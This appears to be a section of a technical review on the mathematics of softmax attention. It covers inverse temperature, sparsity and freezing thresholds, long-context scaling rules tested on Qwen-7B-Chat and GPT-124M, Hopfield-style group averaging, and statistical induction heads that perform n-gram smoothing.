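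One attention step is no longer enough if the prompt vectors are noisy too. In *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes*, Smart, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) construct a deeper network to handle this. Each layer moves every token slightly towards a weighted average of its neighbours, which gradually undoes the noise. A final attention step then compares the original noisy vector with the denoised tokens. The inverse temperature has to be moderate. In simulations with 5,000 tokens, a high one pulled tokens into clumps too early, and a low one averaged so broadly that denoising was slow. Too many layers also make denoising worse, because the tokens eventually collapse together.

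### From one layer to language models

All these models receive vectors whose dot products already measure the similarity the task requires. A language model would have to build such vectors from words in its earlier layers before a head could run a regression on them. It also has feed-forward layers, which could carry out part of the computation, and it trains on text that mixes many tasks. Smart and colleagues say they haven't established their mechanism in trained multi-head transformers and only conjecture that learned weights might approximate it.

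Some indirect evidence comes from larger models. The 2025 denoising paper cites Trockman and Kolter's 2023 observation that trained transformers sometimes have key-query and output matrices close to a multiple of the identity plus small fluctuations, which is the same form the denoising layers learn. But such a key-query matrix only means that a head gives more weight to similar tokens, and a lookup head with a high inverse temperature would do that too.

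A second head doesn't always let softmax attention match linear attention, even in small models. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) trained attention layers to improve a decision policy from experience recorded in the prompt, using the updates of SARSA, a standard algorithm. After training on 100 tasks, linear attention earned an average return of 0.290 on new tasks, against 0.076 for softmax attention with one head and 0.104 with two. Linear attention matched SARSA after training on 5,000 tasks, while both softmax models stopped improving early. A softmax head can't represent the SARSA update exactly, and approximating it takes additional heads. The two-head solution to regression may therefore work largely because the task is simple.

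## The view that the structure of the scores decides

Suppose one token has a score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. Among 1,000 tokens, the top token gets 95.7% of the attention weight. Among 100,000 tokens, it gets 18%, and the other 82% goes to tokens that don't match the query. The longer context alone causes this drop, since the head's parameters and the score gap are the same in both cases.

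On the third view, the same head can therefore be sparse on one text and dense on another. With a gap of *g* and an inverse temperature of $\beta$, the top token's weight in the example is

$$a_{\text{top}} = \frac{e^{\beta g}}{e^{\beta g} + n - 1}$$

The attention weight on the top-scoring token drops below one half when log *n* exceeds $\beta g$, in line with Mohsenvand's rule of thumb. With a gap $g$ of 10 and an inverse temperature $\beta$ of 1, this happens at about 22,000 tokens. Restoring the weight to 95.7% at 100,000 tokens takes a gap of 14.6 or an inverse temperature of 1.46.

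Real rows contain many different scores, so most of the theory is about what should take the place of the single gap *g*.

### Dispersion

The simplest answer uses the range of the scores, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a row. If the range is a fixed amount $\delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, the kind of bound Hahn's proof used. Veličković and colleagues add that no weight can fall below $e^{-\delta}/n$, so all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/*n* as the context grows, which they call dispersion. They show that the range stays bounded in any transformer with a finite vocabulary whose heads read the whole context. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many input vectors. Feed-forward layers are continuous and attention only averages, so the vectors in later layers stay bounded however long the text is, and so do the scores.

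A small model with one attention head was trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, the head concentrated its weight on the largest item. As the set size was repeatedly doubled, the weights became more uniform. The same effect appeared in the first layer of Gemma 2B when the model was prompted for the maximum of longer and longer lists.

The theorem implies that all heads disperse eventually, but the text length this takes depends on $\delta$, and for some heads it is longer than any text. At 5.7, the average range measured in Gemma 2B, no token can hold more than 1% of the weight once the text passes about 30,000 tokens. At 32.7, the widest range in Gemma 7B, the bound still allows one token to hold nearly all the weight at a trillion tokens.

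Raising the inverse temperature of a trained model doesn't always fix the problem. Veličković and colleagues point out that a head sometimes gives the wrong item the top score, especially on inputs larger than those in training. Putting all the weight on that item then excludes the right one from the average, whereas a softer pattern would have included it.

### Random scores and the freezing point

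The range doesn't determine how the scores are distributed between its two ends. A standard starting point is to draw them independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score spread. Physicists use the same assumption in the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. In this model, a system has a huge number of possible states, each with a random energy, and the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. A softmax row has this form if a token's score is minus its energy. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) uses the model to describe transformers before training, when the query and key matrices are random and the scores are close to normal.

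To find where the weight goes, count the tokens at each score. Roughly $n\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$ tokens score about *x*, and each gets a weight proportional to $e^{\beta x}$. Their combined weight is therefore proportional to

$$n\, e^{\beta x - x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

which is largest at $x = \beta\sigma^2$. Most of the weight sits near that score, as long as the row has any tokens there. The expected number is about $n\,e^{-\beta^2\sigma^2/2}$, and this falls below one when

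$$\beta\sigma > \sqrt{2\log n}$$

This is the freezing point. Below it, many tokens with moderately high scores share most of the weight, and each contributes little. Above it, the row has no tokens at the score where the weight would otherwise collect, so the weight falls on the few highest-scoring tokens.

The freezing point is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000. A head with a spread of 4 and an inverse temperature of 1 is therefore frozen on the shorter text but not on the longer one, much like the head in the opening example.

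Giorlandino and Goldt calculate how sparse the frozen pattern is. For very long contexts, the average sum of squared attention weights is zero when $\beta\sigma$ is below its freezing value. Above that value, it equals 1 minus the ratio of the freezing value to $\beta\sigma$. When $\beta\sigma$ is twice the freezing value, the average is one half, the same as for two tokens that share the weight equally.

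They also allow for correlated scores. If every pair of token vectors has a cosine similarity of $\rho$, all the keys share a component. This component adds the same amount to every score in a row and cancels in the softmax, so only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the variance separates the tokens. The spread needed for freezing rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is 2 when $\rho$ is 0.75.

At realistic lengths the change is gradual. Giorlandino and Goldt expect it to begin at about half the freezing value, where a few large exponentials start to dominate the random variation of the softmax denominator. At that point, the statistics view's formula for the effective number of tokens, $n\,e^{-\beta^2\sigma^2}$, gives $\sqrt n$, or about 316 tokens when $n = 100{,}000$.

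If their scores were normally distributed, most of the Gemma heads would have a standard deviation far below the freezing value, which is 4.1 for 4,000 tokens. The highest and lowest of 4,000 independent normal draws are typically about 7.3 standard deviations apart, so a range of 5.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.8. The widest range in Gemma 7B corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.5, slightly above the freezing value.

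### Few large weights and poor coverage

Normally distributed scores produce rows like the bright-spot row. Among 100,000 scores with a standard deviation of 1, about a dozen tokens have weights at least 24 times the uniform share, but together they hold only about 0.4% of the total weight.

For independent normal scores, Yang and Li give the fraction of tokens needed to leave out no more than a share $\eta$ of the weight, in the limit of long contexts:

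$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta) - \sigma\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and the inverse temperature is 1. As with long Gaussian prompts, the exponential weighting raises the mean by $\sigma^2$ without changing the distribution's shape. At a spread of 1, the weight therefore follows a normal distribution over scores centred on 1, and 90% of it lies above a score of −0.28. Since 61% of the tokens score above −0.28, covering 90% of the weight takes 61% of the tokens at any length.

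The share of tokens given by the formula falls from 24% at a spread of 2 to about 4% at a spread of 3. But 4% of 100,000 tokens is still about 4,000, and the number grows in proportion to the context length, so all these patterns are dense by the definition used here.

Yang and Li analyse a single token that matches the query, planted among tokens with normally distributed scores. They find a wide range in which the planted token has the top score but gets almost none of the weight. With 100,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1, the highest random score is usually a little above 4. A planted token with a score of 8 is well above that but gets only 1.8% of the weight. It needs a score of about 12 to get half. The top random score, which the planted token must beat to rank first, grows like the square root of log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens. The score needed for half the weight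 grows faster, like log *n*.

### How fast the gaps must widen

Yang and Li's coverage theorem uses only the ranked scores and does not assume that they are normally distributed. If *G*(*j*) is the gap between the highest score and the *j*-th highest, the token at rank *j* has $e^{-G(j)}$ times the weight of the top token.

Suppose the *j*-th highest score is $\gamma \log j$ below the highest. The attention weights then fall off as $j^{-\gamma}$, and the sum of $j^{-\gamma}$ over all ranks is finite only when $\gamma$ is above 1. In that case, a fixed number of top tokens can hold 90% of the weight however long the context gets. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, the sum grows without limit as tokens are added, so the share held by any fixed number of top tokens keeps shrinking.

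The theorem turns this into bounds. Let *K* be the number of top tokens needed to leave out no more than a share $\eta$ of the weight. If $G(j) \ge \gamma\log j - b$ at every rank, with $\gamma > 1$ and $b \ge 0$, then, rounding up,

$$K \le \left(\frac{e^{b}}{(\gamma-1)\,\eta}\right)^{1/(\gamma-1)}$$

This doesn't depend on *n*. If instead $G(j) \le \gamma'\log j + b'$ at every rank, with $0 \le \gamma' < 1$ and $b' \ge 0$, then

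$$K \ge \frac{(1-\eta)\,e^{-b'}}{2}\; n^{1-\gamma'}$$

The table applies the theorem to rows whose gaps are exactly $\gamma\log j$, with 90% coverage and 100,000 tokens. The last column gives the number actually needed.

| $\gamma$ | Bound from the theorem | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | At most 10 | About 6 |
| 1.5 | At most 400 | About 60 |
| 1 | None | About 30,000 |
| 0.5 | At least 142 | About 81,000 |

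The bounds are loose, and they get looser as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 1.1$, the upper bound is $10^{20}$ tokens, which does not depend on the length of the text but is too large to be useful. The theorem does not cover $\gamma = 1$ because the answer there depends on finer details of the gaps.

The coverage theorem and the freezing point turn out to describe the same boundary. For normal scores, the gaps near the top of the ranking are roughly

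$$G(j) \approx \frac{\beta\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log n}}\,\log j$$

The factor in front of log *j* exceeds 1 exactly when $\beta\sigma$ exceeds the freezing value. Yang and Li note that the score spread can't grow with the context if the parameters are fixed and the token vectors have bounded length. The factor therefore falls as the text gets longer, and for any fixed head with normally distributed scores, $\beta\sigma$ ends up below the freezing value.

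### Counting the rivals near the top

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, start from the gaps between scores instead of their ranks. For each row, they define a counting function *N*(*t*), the number of tokens whose scores lie within *t* of the highest score, including the top token. It rises from 1 to *n* as *t* increases.

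The top token's weight is 1/*Z*, where *Z* is the sum of $e^{-\beta g}$ over the gaps *g* of all the tokens. A token with gap *g* contributes $e^{-\beta g} = \beta\int_g^\infty e^{-\beta t}\,dt$, and adding these up gives

$$Z = \beta\int_0^\infty e^{-\beta t}\, N(t)\, dt$$

Two things compete inside the integral. The count *N*(*t*) grows as the search moves further from the top, and the factor $e^{-\beta t}$ shrinks. To compare them, Hayase and Karakida take the largest value of

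$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0}\ \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

This is the smallest rate for which $N(t) \le e^{\Lambda t}$ at every gap. It is the critical scale for the inverse temperature.

If $\beta$ is above $\Lambda$, replacing *N*(*t*) by $e^{\Lambda t}$ in the integral gives $Z \le \beta/(\beta-\Lambda)$. The top token's weight is then at least $1 - \Lambda/\beta$, so it is at least one half at twice the critical scale and at least 90% at ten times it. If $\beta$ is below $\Lambda$, let $\Delta$ be the gap at which the maximum occurs. The $N(\Delta)$ tokens within that gap each add at least $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ to *Z*, so the top token's weight is at most

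$$N(\Delta)^{-(1-\beta/\Lambda)}$$

At half the critical scale, that is one over the square root of $N(\Delta)$.

When all the other tokens have the same gap *g*, the count jumps from 1 to *n* at *g*, and $\Lambda = \log n / g$. For the gap of 10 in the opening example, the critical scale is 0.69 with 1,000 tokens and 1.15 with 100,000. The pattern changes because the inverse temperature of 1 lies between these two values.

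A less uniform row shows the transition better. Suppose that, out of 10,000 tokens, one has a score 0.5 below the top token's, 98 have scores 4 below it and 9,900 have scores 8 below it. The three ratios are log 2 / 0.5 = 1.39, log 100 / 4 = 1.15 and log 10,000 / 8 = 1.15, so the critical scale is the largest, 1.39.

| Inverse temperature | Top token | Nearest rival | Next 98 | Other 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
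| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 9.0% | 26.7% | 49.4% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 26.2% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

The scores are the same in all three cases, but raising the inverse temperature by a factor of four changes the row from nearly uniform to concentrated on two tokens.

The theory is limited because the critical scale $\Lambda$ marks the point where the top token pulls away from its closest competitors, which need not be the point where the weight leaves the bulk of the context. Hayase and Karakida construct a row in which the second-highest score gets ever closer to the highest as the context grows, while all the others fall further behind. The second-highest score sets the critical scale in this row. Below that scale, the top two tokens end up with half the weight each, so the pattern is already very sparse.

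A pattern below the critical scale is sure to spread over more and more tokens only if $N(\Delta)$ grows without limit. For other cases, a refined scale discounts small groups near the top. For a chosen number *r*, this scale is the largest value of $(\log N(t) - r)/t$ over all *t*. At any inverse temperature below it, the top weight is less than $e^{-r}$. For the row in the table, this guarantees a top weight under 10% at inverse temperatures below 0.86.

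### Why the rules for long contexts disagree

Engineers often raise a model's inverse temperature with the context length *n* so that it can handle longer texts, but they have used different rules, and theorists disagree too. The gap-counting theory explains the disagreement in terms of the gap $\Delta$ between the top score and the bulk of the scores in the context. If the bulk sets the critical scale, the inverse temperature has to grow like $\log n / \Delta$.

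| Growth of the inverse temperature | Source | Gap that would call for it | Factor from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log n}$ | Theory of normal scores | Widens like $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 1.07 |
| $\log n$ | Qwen's language models; SSMax, a modified softmax | Stays the same | 1.15 |
| $(\log n)^2$ | YaRN, a method for extending a model's context | Narrows like $1/\log n$ | 1.33 |

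If scores are normally distributed, a longer text brings higher top scores by chance, so the gap between the top scores and the average widens without any change to the head. The inverse temperature then needs to increase less. YaRN's rule contains a square because YaRN multiplies both the queries and the keys by a factor that grows with log *n*, so the factor enters each score twice. Hayase and Karakida show which gaps would make that rule right, but nobody derived it from such gaps.

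The rules differ greatly in the limit but less at the context lengths people use. In the last column, quadrupling the context raises the inverse temperature by 7% under the slowest rule and 33% under the fastest. YaRN's actual formula gives 30%.

### Tests on Qwen-7B-Chat and GPT-124M

If the theory is right, a model's attention scores alone should be enough to determine its best growth rule. Hayase and Karakida tested this in two ways, writing each rule as a power of log *n*.

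For one test, the researchers used Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. They ran it on books and mathematical papers at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, trying different powers to find the one with which the model best predicted the text. Separately, they measured $\Lambda$ in the model's attention rows at several lengths and fitted a power to its growth. For the other test, they trained GPT-124M, a model the size of GPT-2 small, from scratch on texts of 1,024 tokens and let it learn an inverse temperature for each position.

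| Model and data | Best or learned power | Power predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens, books | 2.5 | 2.31 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens, papers | 2.5 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens, books | 2.0 | 1.76 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens, papers | 2.0 | 1.74 |
| GPT-124M, SlimPajama | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-124M, OpenWebText | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The predictions are correct in every case about whether the best power is above or below 1, and for Qwen they also decrease with length, as the best power does. No single rule would have suited both models. Qwen's default power of 1 wasn't the best choice at these lengths on either kind of text.

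It is still a fairly weak test of the exact numbers. Between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, log *n* grows by only 15%, so small errors in $\Lambda$ become large errors in the power. A true power law would also have the same power at both of Qwen's lengths. Hayase and Karakida measured the scores on nine documents and tried Qwen's powers in steps of 0.5. They trained one GPT-124M model per dataset, and the power each model learns depends on which positions they include. On OpenWebText, it ranges from 0.38 with positions from 10 onwards to 0.62 with positions from 200 onwards.

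They also computed what the top weight in each of Qwen's rows would be at different multiples of that row's critical scale. The median was about 0.1% at a tenth of the critical scale, 15% to 20% at half, 40% to 45% at the critical scale itself and 96% at four times it. Part of this pattern is guaranteed mathematically, because the weights and the critical scale come from the same scores. The measurement is useful because it shows how gradual the transition is in real rows.

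In a row that Hayase and Karakida picked as typical of Qwen at 32,768 tokens, the critical scale was 4.2 and depended on about four tokens with scores within 0.33 of the top score. In a typical GPT-124M row, it depended on about six tokens within 1.1 of the top score. So in practice the critical scale often depends on a few tokens with scores close to the top, as in the worked example. At 32,768 tokens, even the fastest-growing rule in the table multiplies Qwen's scores by only 1.33, less than a third of what the Qwen row would need for its top token to stand out from the others. The theory predicts how the inverse temperature should grow, but not how large it should be.

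### Tokens as points on a sphere

Two other results replace random scores with a geometric picture of the tokens. In Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, the tokens are vectors of length 1, every pair has the same cosine similarity $\rho$, and the query, key and value matrices do nothing. A token's score with itself is $\beta$ and its score with any other token is $\beta\rho$. This is the equal-gap row again, with a gap of $1-\rho$. Setting $\beta = \gamma\log n$, they prove that the behaviour changes abruptly at

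$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Below this threshold, each token averages over all the others, and in the limit a single layer without a residual connection makes all the tokens identical. Above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer changes nothing. At the threshold, a token gives half its weight to itself and half to everything else. If the similarity between tokens starts at $\rho = 0.5$, the layer raises it to 0.8.

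Neither extreme is useful to a model, which is the argument for keeping the inverse temperature near log *n*. The setting is very artificial, because the only sparse pattern available is a token attending to itself. But Chen and colleagues prove that thresholds of the same order still apply when the similarities vary within fixed limits. They also find a middle phase when each token has a group of closer neighbours. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens have a similarity of 0.8 to the query token and the rest have a similarity of 0. At $\beta = \log n$, the 100 neighbours receive 89% of the weight, and the token itself and the remaining tokens receive under 6% each. If the group grows like the square root of *n*, this pattern is dense by definition, though it uses only 1% of the context in this example.

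Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, fix a query and scatter the keys at random over a sphere in *d* dimensions. A longer context then brings keys ever closer to the query, so the gap between the best match and its rivals keeps shrinking. The inverse temperature has to grow much faster to keep up, in proportion to

$$n^{2/(d-1)}$$

The exponent comes from counting keys. At inverse temperature $\beta$, keys within a distance of about $1/\sqrt\beta$ from the query get comparable weight. The sphere's surface has *d* − 1 dimensions, so the number of keys in that patch is proportional to $n\,\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$. At the critical scale, this number stays around one as $n$ grows, and a few of the nearest keys share the weight in random proportions. If $\beta$ grows faster, only the nearest key keeps its weight, and if it grows more slowly, attention averages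 over a growing number of keys around the query.

On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the critical scale by 100. In 11 dimensions the factor is 2.5, and in 65 dimensions it is only 1.15, less than the 1.67 given by the log *n* rule. The relevant dimension is the number of directions in which keys vary near the query, which can be far smaller than the length of the key vectors. Bruno and colleagues see the models as compatible, and take their differing laws as evidence that the right scale depends on the geometry of the competing scores. That seems right, and it also means that we can't use any of the laws to make predictions about language models until someone has measured those models' scores.

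### Where the assumptions fail

Scores in trained models aren't independent draws from a normal distribution. A name often occurs many times in a long text, and all its occurrences may match the same query about equally well. Between 3% and 9% of the rows in Hayase and Karakida's main comparison had an exact tie for the top score. If *m* tokens tie, none of them can get more than 1/*m* of the weight at any inverse temperature, and the critical scale is infinite. Hayase and Karakida left out the tied rows.

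Bruno and colleagues' scaling law still holds when keys are weakly correlated rather than independent, provided that close matches to the query don't come in clusters. Repeated names clearly violate that condition.

Layers also create dependence between the scores. *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) applies the same attention step repeatedly to a set of tokens, each time moving every token 30% of the way towards its attention-weighted average. The scores start as nearly independent normal draws with a spread of 1. For such scores, the random energy model predicts that concentration needs an inverse temperature of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, but in the repeated process a fixed inverse temperature is enough. A token gives slightly more weight to tokens that resemble it and moves towards them, which raises their scores and then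 their weights. Above a certain inverse temperature, this feedback is stronger than the averaging, so the tokens gather into small, widely separated clusters and each token's attention pattern becomes sparse.

This shows that a freezing point calculated from one layer's random scores can be wrong for a stack of layers, but not that language models form such clusters. The vectors in these simulations have as many dimensions as there are tokens, so a fixed difference in similarity produces a score gap that grows like $\sqrt n$, much faster than $\log n$. Gao and colleagues don't expect the effect to survive in the same form when the number of dimensions stays fixed, as it does in a real model. Their simulations also leave out learned matrices and run for as many steps as there are tokens, sometimes thousands.

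The coverage theorem and the gap-counting theory avoid these problems because they apply to any row of scores, but they explain a pattern only once the scores are known. Hayase and Karakida say they don't derive the scores from a model's architecture, data or training. Extrapolating from scores measured at one length is also unreliable. Yang and Li fitted a two-parameter curve to the ranked gaps of several language models at about 4,000 tokens and used it to predict coverage at 128,000. The fits beat a shuffled control in five of six models, but the predicted number of tokens was off by a factor of more than 1.5. The coverage theorem requires its condition to hold at every rank and every length, which a good fit at one length can't establish.

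This theory also covers only the weights, but the output depends on the value vectors too. In the bright-spot row from the start, four tokens hold 23% of the weight and the other 1,996 hold 77%. Suppose that all the value vectors have length 1 and point in unrelated random directions. The four bright tokens then contribute a vector of length about 0.11, while the contributions of the other 1,996 mostly cancel and leave a vector of length about 0.02, so the output mainly reflects the four. If the 1,996 value vectors all point the same way instead, they contribute a vector of length 0.77, and the output mainly reflects them. The scores are identical in both cases, so no theory of score gaps can distinguish the two heads.

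## Heads that select a group of tokens and average over it

A head can give high scores to a group of tokens and low scores to the rest, then return the average of the group's value vectors. This falls between looking up one token and averaging over all of them. The group's size depends on the inverse temperature and on how similar the tokens are.

### Clusters in a Hopfield network

The Hopfield network whose update matches attention has some fixed points close to the average of a group of stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call these metastable states. If the patterns in a group resemble each other and differ from all the rest, repeated updates that start near them converge to such a state.

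The proof gives two conditions. Scale the patterns so that the longest has length 1. Let *R* be the largest distance from a cluster member to the cluster's centre, *m* the number of patterns outside the cluster, and $\Delta$ the margin by which the centre matches itself better than any outside pattern. A fixed point near the centre exists if

$$\beta R^2 < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\beta R} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{4\beta m}{1-\beta R^2}$$

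The first condition keeps the inverse temperature low enough that the softmax can't separate the members from each other, and the second keeps it high enough that the outside patterns get little weight. Both are stricter than necessary, especially when the members differ in many directions.

Suppose ten patterns of length 1 are equally far from one another and each lies 0.1 from their centre, and 1,000 other patterns are at right angles to all ten. The conditions then hold for inverse temperatures from about 33 to almost 100. Attention applies only one update, so the table gives the weights after that update for a query equal to one of the ten.

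| Inverse temperature | Weight on the group of ten | Weight on the pattern equal to the query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 16% |
| 500 | 100% | 97% |

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that the same shift from averages to single memories occurs in diffusion models, where the noise level acts as the temperature.

Selecting a group also affects how the attention entropy responds to temperature. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) proves that as the inverse temperature $\beta$ rises, the entropy falls at a rate of $\beta$ times the variance of the unscaled scores under the attention weights. Members of a tight cluster have nearly equal scores, so the entropy almost stops falling once they hold nearly all the attention weight. In the example, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 50 lowers the entropy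 only from 2.36 to 2.28, which is close to the 2.30 that ten equal weights would give.

Ramsauer and colleagues looked for metastable states in pretrained BERT models by counting the fewest tokens that together receive 90% of a head's attention. For most heads in the last layers, this was between 1/32 and 1/8 of the tokens, or 16 to 64 in a text of 512. The count measures only the size of the group, so it can't show whether the tokens in it resemble each other.

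### Noisy examples of hidden prototypes

Alemanno (2026), in *Attention over noisy examples*, calculates how well a head can recover a prototype that is absent from its input by averaging over a group of noisy copies. There are *K* prototypes, each a random list of *d* entries that are +1 or −1. The head receives *M* noisy copies of each prototype as both keys and values, with no labels to show which copies belong together. Each entry of a copy is correct with probability $(1+r)/2$. The query is another noisy copy, and the head's output, after rounding each entry to +1 or −1, should match the query's prototype.

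One of the simulated datasets had 100 prototypes with 1,000 entries each, and 16 copies of each prototype with about 74% of their entries correct. The outcome depended on the inverse temperature:

- When it is very low, all 100 classes get similar weight, and the output is an average of everything.
- In a middle range, the head pools the copies of the right prototype. At best, 96% of the output's entries were correct.
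- When it is very high, the head returns the single closest copy, with about 76% of its entries correct. Alemanno calls this memorisation.

Two statistics track these regimes. *W* is the total weight on copies of the right prototype, and $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of tokens within that class. As the inverse temperature rises, *W* climbs from 1/*K* to 1, and $M_{\text{eff}}$ later falls from *M* to 1. Leaving out a usually small term, which comes from each entry of the query influencing its own reconstruction, they determine the accuracy:

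$$\text{share correct} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\right)\right], \qquad \rho = e + \frac{1+e}{K-1}\left(\frac{1-W}{W}\right)^2, \qquad e = \frac{1-r^2}{r^2 M_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for a normal distribution, and $\rho$ is a noise-to-signal ratio. The first part of $\rho$, *e*, is the noise left after averaging $M_{\text{eff}}$ copies, and the second comes from weight on the wrong classes. With *W* = 1 and all 16 copies pooled equally, $\rho$ is 0.2 and the formula gives 98.7%, the accuracy of a majority vote among the copies. The formula overestimates accuracy once a few copies hold most of the weight.

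In this dataset, the head does best when only about half its weight is on the right class. The other half goes to 99 wrong classes whose prototypes are unrelated, so their contributions mostly cancel and add only 0.012 to $\rho$. Moving that weight to the right class would take a higher inverse temperature, which would make the weights within the class less even and hurt more than the shift would help. Measuring only the share of weight on relevant tokens would therefore make half of this head's attention look wasted.

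The middle range widens as the vectors get longer, because its two ends depend on different properties of the scores. Copies of the right prototype outscore the others by about $\beta d r^2$ on average. This difference must be of order log *K* at the lower end of the range, so the lower end falls like 1/*d*. Within the right class, scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{d(1-r^2)}$. The upper end is the freezing point for *M* random scores, where this standard deviation equals $\sqrt{2\log M}$, so it falls only like $1/\sqrt d$. The ratio of the upper end to the lower end therefore grows like $\sqrt d$, apart from logarithmic factors. In Alemanno's simulations, where the number of prototypes grew along with *d*, this ratio was four at *d* = 250 and ten at *d* = 4,000.

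Real attention heads have far fewer dimensions. With 64 dimensions and otherwise the same dataset, the formulas allow the inverse temperature to vary by at most a factor of 1.6, so a head of that size would have little room for error.

Alemanno also trained a head to restore corrupted copies, letting gradient descent choose the keys and the inverse temperature. The learned keys stayed close to the copies, but the inverse temperature was 2.4 to 10 times higher than the best value for recovering prototypes. When Alemanno lowered it by hand, the trained head did as well as one that used the copies themselves as keys.

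### When a class has no single prototype

On the random data, pooling looks like generalisation and freezing looks like overfitting. Alemanno then tested the head on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing), using 256 images from each of ten classes as keys. The head assigned each test image to the class that received the most total weight.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
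| Accuracy using the majority-vote image of each class | 71% | 62% |
| Best accuracy of the attention head | 90% | 80% |
| Inverse temperature at the best accuracy, relative to the freezing point | 2.4 times | 2.3 times |
| Effective number of examples within the right class, of 256 | About 3 | About 10 |

On both datasets, accuracy was highest at inverse temperatures well beyond the freezing point. People write a 7 in several ways, and the average of all of them doesn't closely resemble any one 7. A sharper head averages only a few images close to the query, so its output is a prototype of one style. On MNIST, accuracy stayed level when the inverse temperature rose further, so the head gained nothing from averaging several images instead of using the nearest one. On fashion-MNIST, averaging a small group was about 3 percentage points more accurate than using the nearest image, but that difference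 is within the variation between samples.

The best group size therefore depends on the data, and the freezing point alone doesn't show whether a head generalises. The best inverse temperature also depends on how success is measured. The output most closely resembled the class's majority-vote image at inverse temperatures in the middle range, well below those that gave the best classification.

### Averaging what followed

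Induction heads can also average over a group. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. Each sequence came from a new chain with its own random transition probabilities, which the model had to estimate from the sequence itself.

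As in an ordinary induction circuit, a first-layer head records each state's predecessor. The second-layer head then attends equally to every state that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The average of their value vectors gives the frequency of each successor. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. They found that trained two-layer models had the expected attention patterns and made close to the best possible predictions.

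In the sequence A B A C A B B A B A, the current state is the final A, and the four earlier As were followed by B, C, B and B. A statistical induction head gives each of those four successors a weight of 25%, so it predicts B with probability 75% and C with 25%. The table compares this with other ways of using the same ten states. The next part explains the variants in the last two rows.

| Prediction for the next state | A | B | C |
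|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all ten states | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Copy what followed the latest earlier A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average what followed every earlier A | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| The same average with a score gap of only 2 | 12% | 67% | 21% |
| The same average with a start token | 14% | 57% | 29% |

This head selects tokens as strictly as a lookup head does, but its pattern is dense by definition. If a third of the states are As, the number of tokens that share the weight grows in proportion to sequence length.

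### Two kinds of smoothing

In the example, A has never followed A, so a head that uses raw frequencies gives that transition a probability of zero after only four observations. Long before transformers, statistical language models corrected this by smoothing, which moves some probability to events that haven't occurred yet. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention can do this in two ways.

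One way is to keep the score gap small. Suppose matches score only 2 above the other candidates, which are the states after a B or a C. Each match then gets about 7.4 times the weight of a non-match, and the five non-matches together get 14% of the total weight. The prediction is therefore a mixture of 74% the frequencies after A and 26% the overall frequencies of the nine states that have a predecessor. This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, except that Jelinek–Mercer fixes the proportions in advance, while the head's proportions depend on the sequence. If only one of the nine candidates followed an A, the frequencies after A would make up 42% of the mixture, and if none did, the head would predict the overall frequencies.

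A start token, which many models place at the beginning of every text, can have the same effect. If its value vector represents an equal mixture of all states, any weight on it adds the same imaginary count to each state. With three states, the start token needs three times the weight of a match to add one count per state. In the example, it gets 3/7 of the weight and each match gets 1/7, which turns the counts of 0, 3 and 1 into 1, 4 and 2. This is Laplace smoothing, and it gives the best possible prediction if all transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) derives this smoothing for patterns on grids.

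The start token changes the prediction here, although its 43% share of the weight makes it look like an attention sink. Its share also shrinks as evidence accumulates, to 3% after 100 matches.

D'Angelo and colleagues checked these mechanisms in transformers trained on chains with five states, where the next state depends on the last two. Models without a start token gave weight to exact matches and also to positions where only one of the two states matched. Models with a start token used it together with the exact matches. Both kinds of model came close to the best possible prediction, whereas counting only exact matches did badly on short sequences.

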